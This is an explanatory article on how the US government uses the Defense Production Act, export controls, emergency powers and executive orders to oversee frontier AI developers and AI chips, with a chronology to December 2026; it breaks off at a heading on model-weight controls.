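# Governing advanced AI under existing laws and emergency powers

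## How a government can act on AI without a new law

Governing AI under existing laws means using powers that the executive already holds. In the United States, the main ones are the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct and survey industry for national defense; export controls on goods and technology with both civilian and military uses, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs; emergency powers over economic dealings with foreigners; and the conditions that the government attaches to its own contracts. Congress wrote none of these laws with frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) in mind, but Presidents Biden and Trump have both applied some of them to such models or to the chips used to train and run them.

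*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI written while Biden was in office, examines whether eleven groups of existing powers could together support a full system for tracking and licensing advanced AI. It concludes that a complete system would almost certainly need new legislation. Several of the powers could still do part of the job. Which part depends on the legal form of the government's action and the stage of a model's life at which it applies.

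### From statutes to letters

A statute is a law that the legislature passes. In the United States, both houses of Congress must approve the same text, and then the president must sign it or Congress must override the president's veto. This process is slow, but a statute is hard to undo because only another statute or a court can remove it. The exception is a statute with a sunset, a date on which it expires unless Congress renews it.

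An executive order is a written instruction from the president, usually to the president's own agencies. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide for members of Congress, describes the customary process. The White House budget office circulates a draft, other agencies comment, commonly over three rounds, Justice Department lawyers check that the order is legal, and the president signs it. President Kennedy set out the core of this process in 1962, but presidents face no penalty for skipping it, and some have. *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions*, by the Congressional Research Service, notes that orders appeal to presidents because they can act without waiting for Congress or for an agency's rulemaking. But the president or a successor can revoke an order just as easily, by signing another. In one case the report traces, Bill Clinton reversed his predecessor's order in February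 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's in January 2009, each within weeks of taking office.

A regulation is a rule that an agency makes under a power granted by statute, and it binds companies directly. Normally the agency publishes a draft, takes public comments, publishes a final text and then waits 30 days. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) often moves faster by issuing an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the public comments on it. One example is the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. It took effect on 13 January 2025, and BIS accepted comments until 15 May, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which changed the licensing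 of chip sales to China, took effect on the day it was published. Suspending a regulation can be nearly as quick. A notice in the Federal Register (2025), the government's official gazette, suspended parts of an export rule for a year from 10 November 2025, 41 days after BIS had published the rule.

Guidance is an agency's explanation of how it reads a law or intends to enforce it. Officials can publish and withdraw it quickly because it is not supposed to change anyone's legal duties. The line between guidance and a binding rule can blur, as it did with the Diffusion Rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to start complying, Commerce announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, decided a year later that this blanket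 refusal was itself a "rule" that Commerce should have sent to Congress before it could take effect. The regulation had stayed in force on paper, and exporters had to weigh the risk of a later prosecution, since the government has five years to bring a case. *Controls In The Cloud* (Holland & Knight, 2026) reports that Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the regulation only with a new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, eighteen months after the press release.

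The quickest binding instrument is a directive to one company. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send a company an "is-informed" letter, notifying it that it now needs a licence for a named export. According to the Institute for Law & AI, BIS sent one to the chip designer Nvidia on 26 August 2022 about sales of certain chips to China and Russia. The requirement applied at once, with no draft or public comment. Officials can withdraw such a letter with as little public process.

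Officials can also ask companies to act, or negotiate a promise from them, without relying on a statute. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to hold back a model temporarily, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group ARI. In late September Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which Trump called morally binding, the Czech news site iDNES.cz (2026) reported. In October a new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to report incidents and warned that failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. A company may find it very unwise to refuse, even without a legal duty to comply.

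### What the president has to point to

No statute gives the president a general power to issue orders. Richards explains that an order has the force of law only if it rests on the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or on a power that Congress has delegated. Regulations list their legal authority. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* amended a part of the export regulations whose "Authority" line lists the export-control statute, the main emergency economic statute and several executive orders going back to 1994.

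When someone challenges a president's order, courts often start from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a separate opinion, which judges still use, that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized the action, weakest when the action goes against Congress's will, and uncertain when Congress has been silent. Government lawyers therefore have a strong reason to look for a statute, even an old one, that supports an AI measure.

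Some statutory powers are available only after the president declares a national emergency. The statute presidents most often use this way is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets them restrict transactions with a foreign interest. It was the sole or main statute in 65 of the 71 emergencies that the Institute for Law & AI counted. The threat must come at least in substantial part from abroad, but the declaration need not be recent or concern AI. When Biden's October 2023 order told Commerce to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers, it relied on an emergency over foreign hacking that Obama had declared in April 2015. A more drastic emergency power, section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, might conceivably let a president close or seize data centers. No president has used it, and the Institute doubts that one will use it for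 AI.

The DPA, the export-control statute and the law on government purchasing need no declaration at all.

### Hardware, training and release

A developer trains a frontier model by running a very large calculation on thousands of specialised chips, usually for weeks or months. The calculation starts from more or less random numbers and gradually adjusts them until the model predicts its training material well. Engineers measure this processing, called compute, in operations. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, would apply only to developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

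Training a model produces its weights, which are numbers stored in a set of files. Anyone who has those files, the software to run them and enough chips can run the model. Most American frontier developers keep the weights on servers they control and sell access over the internet. The developer can then refuse a customer, filter requests or switch the model off, so a government can order it to do those things. Other developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. An order to the developer has no effect on copies that people have already downloaded.

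A government can therefore act at three stages, and the Institute for Law & AI sorts government powers by roughly the same three.

Hardware is the easiest stage of AI development for a government to monitor. Advanced chips are physical goods that few companies make and that have to cross borders, so export controls suit them well. Training is harder to monitor because a data center training a model looks from outside like any other busy data center, and the government mostly has to rely on what the developer reports. Biden's 2023 executive order used the survey power in the Defense Production Act to require developers to report their training runs, the security of their model weights and the results of their safety tests.

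At the release stage, the government can attach conditions to its own purchases, restrict sales of access to foreigners, or bring a consumer-protection case if a product deceives people. But export rules generally exempt software that its owner has already made public. Partly for that reason, the Bureau of Industry and Security's Diffusion Rule controlled the weights of only certain closed-weight models. Companies needed a licence to send those weights abroad, but the rule could not stop a company from publishing its weights.

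The stages also overlap. A company in China can rent a chip in Malaysia instead of importing one, so the November 2026 rule requires a licence for chips going to any data center, anywhere, that supplies more than a set amount of remote computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. Different rules apply to remote access to a model. A developer can also use a finished model internally for months before any customer sees it, and older laws hardly cover this period between training and release. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the FRONTIER Act names this "internal use" alongside development and deployment, and would let the Commerce Secretary suspend any of them if there is an imminent catastrophic risk.

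### Why officials reach for old powers

The case for using existing powers is mostly about speed. In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of Nvidia's best AI chips to China. Nvidia altered the designs to comply and kept selling, and BIS took until October 2023 to close the gap, even with one of the fastest procedures in government. A prescriptive statute would have been slower to write and much slower to correct. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) makes a similar argument, favoring laws that force companies to disclose their safety plans because AI "changes faster than prescriptive rules can track".

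The FRONTIER Act shows how slow passing a new AI law can be. On 4 June, Roll Call reported that Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had agreed on a draft that would override state AI laws for three years (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). They introduced the bill on 23 July. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a rewritten version that would leave stricter state laws standing, but Obernolte had not signed on to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, considered the override far too long, telling a panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

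Still, Congress is slow partly because its members disagree. Senators introduced a bipartisan bill on building permits and data-center electricity in September 2026, according to Crowell & Moring, and Trump signed what appears to be the same measure on 3 December, less than three months later (Neenan, 2026, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*). An executive who uses existing powers saves time but also avoids having to persuade a majority, and the Institute for Law & AI thinks that a licensing program for a transformative technology should almost never be created that way.

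As of 4 December 2026, Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI. The permitting law covers power supply and construction, not models. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that three bills on chip exports had just been added to the annual defense bill, but neither house had yet voted on the final package. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that would put a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. That draft had gone no further than the House bill. The states have moved sooner. Tam's *United States* lists California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (in effect since January 2026), New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027), an Illinois law with yearly independent audits from 2028, and a narrower Connecticut law on internal risk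 reporting and whistleblowers.

### Chronology, October 2023 to December 2026

- October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which uses the DPA to demand reports from developers of the most powerful models.
- 13 January 2025: the AI Diffusion Rule takes effect, with its control on closed model weights.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes Biden's order on his first day back in office.
- 13 May 2025: Commerce announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule.
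- 1 July 2025: the Senate votes 99 to 1 to strike a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast recalls.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14365, which directs a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws.
- June 2026: the administration, in ARI's words, "effectively restricted" the deployment of the developer Anthropic's most capable models.
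- 29 September 2026: Trump and six technology companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
- October 2026: Trump sets up the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.
- 19 November 2026: a new BIS rule rescinds the Diffusion Rule and extends chip controls to rented computing power.
- 3 December 2026: White House officials and the six companies agree on dates for outside auditors and board reviews, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

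## The Defense Production Act: reports, priority orders and voluntary agreements

Congress passed the DPA in September 1950, during the Korean War, in seven parts called titles. Four of them, including one that let the government condemn private property, had ended by the middle of 1953, according to footnotes in the official text, U.S. Congress' *The Defense Production Act* (1950). Of the remaining three, Title I lets the president move government orders to the front of a company's queue, Title III lets the president pay for production, and Title VII includes a power to gather information and protection from antitrust suits. These three are also temporary, but Congress keeps extending them. The extension in force in February 2026 ran through that September, according to law professor Alan Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026).

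The Act applies to AI because Congress has repeatedly widened its definition of "national defense", which now covers energy production, homeland security, stockpiling and space as well as military programs. In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Colin Grabow (2026) objects that the wider definition has turned a wartime law into a general tool that presidents of both parties use to intervene in the economy.

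Presidents rarely use these powers personally. Executive Order 13603, signed in 2012, delegates most of them to departments, and Covington's *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026) describes it as the government's operating manual for the Act. Trump amended the order in March 2026 and again in September, when the White House's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026) rewrote the clause on the Energy Secretary's powers. By amending the order, a president can also change which official can send a company a DPA order.

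### Reports on training runs

Section 705, in Title VII, lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including by demanding reports, inspecting premises and taking sworn testimony. Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to use this power on companies developing or intending to develop "dual-use foundation models". The Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a proposed rule from BIS, reproduces the definition. Such a model learns from broad data, works in many contexts and has at least tens of billions of parameters (weights). It also performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious security risk, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or finding ways to break into computer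 systems. A model could meet the definition even if it had safeguards that blocked dangerous requests.

These companies had to report:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm, and what the company had done in response.

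Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

Nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do before training it, so the reporting duty depended on the amount of computation, which a company can calculate in advance. The threshold for a training run was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The duty also covered a computing cluster if its theoretical maximum exceeded 10^20 operations per second and, under BIS's proposed update, the network linking its machines ran faster than 300 gigabits per second. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would take between eleven and twelve days to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs would take longer because they get less than the theoretical maximum from their chips.

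BIS sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to the companies it had identified. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, by Josh Boak (2024) of the Associated Press, quotes Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, as saying that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". But companies did not yet have to follow a common testing standard, so their results were hard to compare. By September, Commerce had collected first responses from major developers and providers of computing power, according to *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The responses are not public, and Section 705 forbids officials to disclose confidential answers unless the president determines that keeping them secret would harm national defense.

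The rule that BIS proposed on 11 September 2024 would have made the survey quarterly. A company would email BIS about any training run or cluster above the thresholds that was under way or planned for the next six months. BIS would reply with questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. It would then have 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify anything still unclear. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have to confirm this for seven more quarters before it could stop reporting.

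BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. If all 15 had to answer, each would spend about 330 hours, or roughly eight weeks of one person's work, which is very little for a company that can afford such a training run.

BIS would not approve or reject anything at any point in this process. A company could report that its model was good at finding software vulnerabilities and then release it the next day. Buchanan's hope that the government would know a model was safe before release therefore depended on companies choosing to act on their own results, or on the government finding another power to stop them.

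The rule never took effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as a proposal in mid-November 2024, and Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had issued a final version. The revocation did not change section 705 or the 2012 delegation order, so a later administration could survey AI companies again without a new AI law, provided Congress has kept the DPA in force.

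### Whether section 705 reaches that far

Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some industry lobbyists questioned whether Biden could use the DPA this way. Some objected that the Act is about production, not restriction, or that AI was not a national emergency. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, contrasted the order's concerns about "societal harms", such as discriminatory algorithms and lost jobs, with the Cold War defense law that Biden used to impose testing and reporting.

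The Institute for Law & AI considers the first two of these arguments legally dubious, and the text of the Act supports this view. A duty to answer questions does not restrict training or release. Section 705 also does not require an emergency. It covers whatever information is "necessary or appropriate" to administering the Act, and the Act defines national defense to include many peacetime activities.

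The critics have a stronger argument on history. BIS had mostly used section 705 for studies of particular industries, such as a review of the supply chains for communications technology that it finished in February 2022. Its last study of the American AI industry was from 1994. These were one-time studies, whereas Biden's order demanded information "on an ongoing basis", with no end date. President George H. W. Bush said in 1992 that collecting such data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people who own and work in American businesses. His remark does not bind courts, but the Institute thinks that it helps show how unusual Biden's use of section 705 was, and that the order raised potentially troubling questions of executive overreach.

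The January 2024 survey looked much like BIS's earlier work, but the quarterly rule departed from it. Still, the statute lets the president require "reports and the keeping of such records", which sounds more like a continuing duty than a single questionnaire. It also says the power "includes" industry studies, so studies are probably just one example of what the government may do.

The government's harder task was to connect the reports to defense production. In the Federal Register, BIS noted that makers of aircraft, satellites and security software already build AI into their products. It reasoned that the government needs to know who is developing the best models so that it can decide whether to stimulate more development. BIS said the government also needs test results, because an unreliable model could cause a fatal accident in military use, and details of security, because an enemy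 could sabotage or manipulate a weakly guarded model. Finally, it said the government needs to know about dangerous capabilities so that the defense industry can prepare for adversaries that may use them.

This reasoning is most convincing for questions about which American companies can supply advanced AI, which a defense planner would want to know. It is weaker for questions about whether a model can copy itself, which the rule also covered. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the answers would show whether the government had to invest in countermeasures, but its announcement emphasised more broadly that the reports would help ensure AI technologies "meet stringent standards for safety and reliability". A judge could have cited that statement as evidence that BIS was using a law on industrial capacity to regulate AI safety.

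No company had sued when the Institute wrote, and the revocation removed the reason to sue. The government probably had the better argument on the wording alone, but no court has decided whether section 705 supports a permanent reporting system.

### Priority ratings and allocations

Title I gives the president two powers, and they work quite differently.

A priority order lets the government buy something ahead of a supplier's other customers. An agency marks its contract with one of two ratings, DO or the higher DX, under regulations that BIS administers. The supplier has to schedule DO orders ahead of unrated work and DX orders ahead of both. If a cloud company has promised its spare chips to a bank for June and the Pentagon places a DO order for the same chips, the bank has to wait. If a DX order then arrives, the DO order has to wait as well. Nadia Schadlow's *Rebooting Defense Production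 Act* describes the traditional case, in which a copper supplier serves an arms maker before any commercial customer.

A company can refuse a rated order on limited grounds. By default, it may turn down an order for a product or service it does not supply, or an order from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. But Commerce can override both defaults, and a company that defies a valid order risks criminal penalties. Rozenshtein describes priority orders as the Act's workhorse. The government uses them routinely in defense procurement, including for software and IT services.

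An allocation lets the government decide who receives a scarce product and on what conditions, whether or not it is buying any itself. During the Korean War, it rationed aluminum and copper this way between military and civilian factories. According to the Institute for Law & AI, no administration has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. The Institute suspects that officials are unsure how far the power legitimately extends. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court cited by Rozenshtein, thinks its sweeping wording is the kind that executive-branch lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching". Officials who suspect that a court would read the power narrowly have a reason not to use it.

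Presidents have also rarely needed the allocation power. According to the Institute, agencies obtained masks and ventilators with priority orders during the COVID-19 pandemic, though Rozenshtein counts some redirection of medical supplies as compelled contracting or allocation. Congress may narrow the power further. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would stop presidents from controlling the civilian distribution of any material for more than a year, with one possible extension of up to 180 days.

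The Institute sketches a scheme to allocate scarce AI chips only to developers who met safety requirements written by BIS. This would amount to a partial licensing system for frontier models. Guidance from the committee that coordinates use of Title I gives the idea some support. It lists terrorism, cyberattacks, pandemics and catastrophic disasters among the threats that the powers can address, and people worried about frontier models cite all of these. But the Institute calls the scheme unprecedentedly aggressive and does not expect anyone to try it.

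### Ordering a company to supply, change or stop a model

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and threatened to invoke the DPA unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic's contract ruled out using its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted its AI contracts to permit any lawful use. The Associated Press's Wyatte Grantham-Philips reported in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* that officials warned the Act would give the military broader authority over Anthropic's products.

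Rozenshtein assumes that Hegseth had Title I in mind and says the strength of the government's legal case depends on what an order would demand. The government would have a strong case if it only wanted access to the ordinary version of Claude ahead of other customers. Priority orders are usually used this way, but the two sides were not arguing about that kind of access.

The government could instead demand the same model without the contractual limits. It could argue that it would be buying an existing product on different terms, since the weights and capabilities would be identical. Anthropic could answer that the limits are part of the service it sells, that it offers no unrestricted version to anyone, and that the DPA does not clearly let the government order a new product. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad language on allocation slightly favors the government, because it lets the president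 distribute services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. He also cites Charlie Bullock, who has written on the DPA and AI, for the view that neither side is certain to win.

An order to retrain Claude so that it no longer refused certain requests would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Some federal agencies believe they can require companies to accept contracts for things the companies do not normally make, but Baker objects that Congress should have said so clearly if it meant that. The major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress for agency powers of vast significance, supports this objection. The government's best textual argument is that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology.

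The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request, finding that Congress had chosen not to grant the power the FBI wanted. The Pentagon would start from a stronger position because the DPA expressly allows some compulsion, while the FBI relied on a general statute about court orders. Anthropic might also argue that the First Amendment protects its choices about how a model responds as editorial decisions, but courts have not settled whether the amendment covers training.

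None of these arguments reached a judge. By that Friday, Lawfare reported, the administration had apparently dropped the DPA threat and moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. That move led to lawsuits with mixed results, according to the congressional researchers Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Rozenshtein noticed a tension between the two threats, since a DPA order would have treated Anthropic's technology as essential to national defense, while the designation treated the company as a danger to it.

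The law firm Jones Walker describes the DPA threat as probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in American history, because it sought to make a company redesign the safety of its product. That description fits a demand for retraining, but Rozenshtein thought the Pentagon more likely wanted only to remove the contractual limits, which would be a smaller intrusion. Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren accused the administration of trying to "extort American companies", and she and fellow Democrat Andy Kim warned that such use would break the Act's long-standing bipartisan support, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

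Title I is weakest as a way to stop a dangerous model because it contains no power to forbid a product. The Institute suggests that the government could act indirectly, by ordering a developer to put other work first, which would leave less capacity for the model, or by using allocation to steer chips away from the developer. Either approach would use a law meant to increase production to limit it, so the critics' distinction between production and restriction is persuasive here. The government would also have to order a great deal of work to occupy a company that can spend billions on its next model.

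Officials reportedly considered something similar in November 2026. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia on 12 November, and the board unanimously reinstated him on 23 November. The Washington Post then reported that Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, had discussed using the DPA as leverage to bring him back. The Act gives the president no power to choose a company's chief executive, but according to one person quoted by the Post, the idea was that the government could "force Nvidia to shift more of its production to military projects", which would cut into the company's profits, as Tom's Hardware relates in *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia*.

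The Pentagon denies this. An official said that the conversations "never happened" and that neither Hegseth nor his deputies had made such a proposal, according to Hindustan Times' *Pentagon denies Hegseth, other officials weighed using Cold War-era law*. The official spoke anonymously, as did the Post's sources, and it is unclear whether the idea ever reached Trump. Free Press Journal's *Pete Hegseth, Pentagon Officials Discussed Using Wartime Law To Pressure Nvidia Board* reports that the board's members did not see the talks as a threat, according to a person familiar with their thinking. It also reports that Bill Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute thinks the law does not support tying up Nvidia in government contracts. If he is right, the similar plan for slowing an AI developer would fail too.

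Even an order that would lose in court can influence a company. Rozenshtein writes that Anthropic would probably have had to comply under protest while asking a judge for an emergency halt, because defying the order could be a crime. An executive who expects to win eventually may still want to avoid weeks of forced compliance, and the government can easily threaten to issue an order.

### Paying for production

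Title III lets the president subsidize products that are needed for national defense and that the market does not supply enough of, through purchase commitments, loans and loan guarantees. The president must personally determine that the product is essential and that Title III is the most cost-effective way to get it. A House bill would shift those determinations to agency officials and the committee that coordinates the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

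Biden used Title III in March 2023 to support domestic production of printed circuit boards and advanced chip packaging, on which AI hardware depends. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the government could attach conditions to Title III contracts, for example by requiring a subsidised chip factory to help track where its chips go. However, a company could avoid the conditions by declining the money, and the program can spend only what Congress has put into its fund.

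### Approved agreements between competitors

Two competing AI developers that agreed to delay a model could face antitrust lawsuits from customers or the government, even if safety was their only motive. Section 708 of the DPA gives companies a defense against civil and criminal antitrust claims for actions they take under an approved "voluntary agreement."

A lawyers' primer on the legal-news site Mondaq describes the procedure for voluntary agreements. The president authorises an agency to sponsor an agreement, and the agency consults the industry in meetings normally open to the public. The agency then drafts the text with the antitrust authorities and the Department of Homeland Security, which runs the process. Before the agreement can take effect, the attorney general must consult the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and find that the agreement is necessary for a national-defense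 objective that no less restrictive alternative could reasonably achieve. The government ordinarily publishes the text, and the attorney general reports on its effects to Congress every year.

The protection covers only what companies do to develop or carry out the agreement, and it excludes deliberate antitrust violations. No court has published a decision on its limits. The primer therefore advises companies to wait until the agreement is approved before coordinating, and then to stay within its terms.

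According to the primer, Trump has used section 708 twice in his second term, neither time for AI. On 11 June 2026, citing "systemic constraints" in the munitions industry, he authorised agreements that let manufacturers share supply-chain data and coordinate production. It was not immediately clear what these agreements would add to the government's existing talks with contractors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Taps Defense Act to Boost Stockpiles Worn by Iran War* (2026). The other use was an agreement that lets nuclear-fuel companies plan capacity together, from mining to recycling.

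The Institute thinks AI developers could use the same procedure to share information about dangerous capabilities, do safety research together, adopt common standards, or even pause or pace the growth of their training runs. The case for a common safety standard is fairly good, because the government could repeat the reasoning BIS gave for its reporting rule, that the military needs models that are reliable and hard to steal. The attorney general might still ask whether a less restrictive arrangement would be enough. A separate statute on cooperative research already gives standards organisations some antitrust protection by limiting damages and having courts weigh a project's benefits against its harm to competition.

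An agreement on pace would be a much bigger step. If several developers promised not to begin any training run above 10^27 operations before a certain date, competitors would be agreeing to limit what they make, which is close to the core of what antitrust law forbids. The munitions and nuclear agreements, by contrast, both exist to increase supply. To approve a pace agreement, the attorney general would have to find that slower development serves national defense and that nothing milder, such as shared testing, would work. The statute's wording does not rule this out, since it covers agreements that "help provide for the national defense", but an administration that saw AI as a race with China would be unlikely to make that finding.

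Such an agreement would also bind only the companies that signed it. Developers abroad could carry on, and an American company that refused to join would gain an advantage over those that did. The process also takes time. Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official responsible for industrial policy, said of the munitions arrangement that it took "nine months to make this work", according to Defense One's *Defense Business Brief* (2026).

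Section 708 agreements are also meant to be voluntary. In October 2026, the Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* argued that recent AI commitments were voluntary in name only, because an official of the new AI task force had said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". An agreement approved under Section 708 would at least be published, and the attorney general would have to justify it.

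## Export controls on AI chips and model weights

The US limits sales of AI chips abroad under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which, unlike the DPA, has no expiry date. FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a copy of BIS's official explanation of the Diffusion Rule, quotes Congress's declaration that national security "requires that the United States maintain its leadership" in science, engineering and manufacturing. An official can read this as a reason to keep American technology away from rivals, or as a reason to sell it widely so that American companies stay ahead. The Biden and Trump administrations have favored different readings, and the chip rules have changed accordingly.

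### Lists, end uses and letters

BIS carries out the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. Their core is the Commerce Control List, which has more than 3,000 items according to the Institute for Law & AI. An item can be a physical product, software or data. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". Whether a listed item needs a licence usually depends on its destination.

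Other controls depend on the customer or the use. BIS keeps an Entity List of companies and people who cannot receive specified American goods without a licence. In December 2022 it added major Chinese developers and makers of AI chips that it linked to the military. Two years later it announced 140 more additions, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024). An exporter also needs a licence, even for ordinary goods, if it knows that the buyer will use them to make missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

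Nvidia designs its chips in California but has them made in Taiwan, so a law that covered only goods leaving American ports would miss most AI chips. BIS therefore uses a "foreign direct product" rule. Under the version for AI chips, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a chip made abroad falls under US regulations if the chip, or the main equipment in the factory that made it, is the direct product of certain American technology or software. The chip stays under those regulations even inside a foreign-made server.

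These controls all rest on published rules, but BIS can also act without one by sending a company a confidential "is-informed" letter when it sees a risk of a prohibited use. Nvidia received one in August 2022 because of the risk that customers in China and Russia would use its chips for military purposes. The letter stopped unlicensed sales until the public rule followed six weeks later, on 7 October, whereas a published draft would have given Chinese customers time to stock up. But a letter binds only the company that receives it, and competitors may not know that it exists. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used the same tool on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models.

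### From China to the whole world

The 2022 rule targeted China. Biden's Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned chip companies that if they redesigned a chip to get around a limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day." Chinese companies could also get around the controls by buying through a subsidiary or a dealer in another country, so BIS required licences for more destinations and for Chinese-owned companies anywhere. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), exports to about 40 countries needed licences.

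The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went much further, requiring a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions. BIS cited much the same dangers as in its reporting rule, plus mass surveillance, but argued that advanced models could also bring large benefits if trustworthy companies ran them under secure conditions. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) added the commercial aim that "the world's AI runs on American rails".

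Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) describes three groups of countries:

- Eighteen allies, including Japan, the United Kingdom and France, were exempt from the caps.
- About 120 countries could import chips up to a cap.
- Adversaries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, could not buy them.

The exemption came with conditions. A buyer in an allied country had to certify that it would not pass the chips to companies from outside the allied group, or rent them to such companies to train models that the rule controlled. A cloud company that helped a customer from a capped country train such a model also had to ask whether the customer planned to take the weights abroad.

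Data centres in capped countries could get more chips if BIS approved their operators. The operators had to meet standards for physical security, cybersecurity and staff, and report to BIS. An American or allied company could get approval to build in many countries at once, but it had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in allied countries and could put no more than 7% in any one capped country. Microsoft, for example, could build in India without using up India's cap if it stayed within these limits.

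### How many chips a capped country could import

BIS measures chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip when the 2023 rules came out, can do about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. The conversion in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, gives the same figure.

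The Diffusion Rule allowed each capped country 790 million TPP (total processing performance) of chips for 2025 to 2027, or about 49,000 H100s at 16,000 TPP each. A country that bought newer, faster chips would get fewer.

Small orders did not count towards the national cap. One buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,680 H100s. Twenty universities and companies could together have imported about 33,600 a year this way.

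The cap was large enough to permit some frontier training by a government willing to concentrate its chips. All 49,000 chips, running in one cluster at their theoretical maximum, could have performed 10^26 operations in 23 to 24 days. The cap would have made it much harder to train several models of that size at once while also serving millions of users.

### The control on weights

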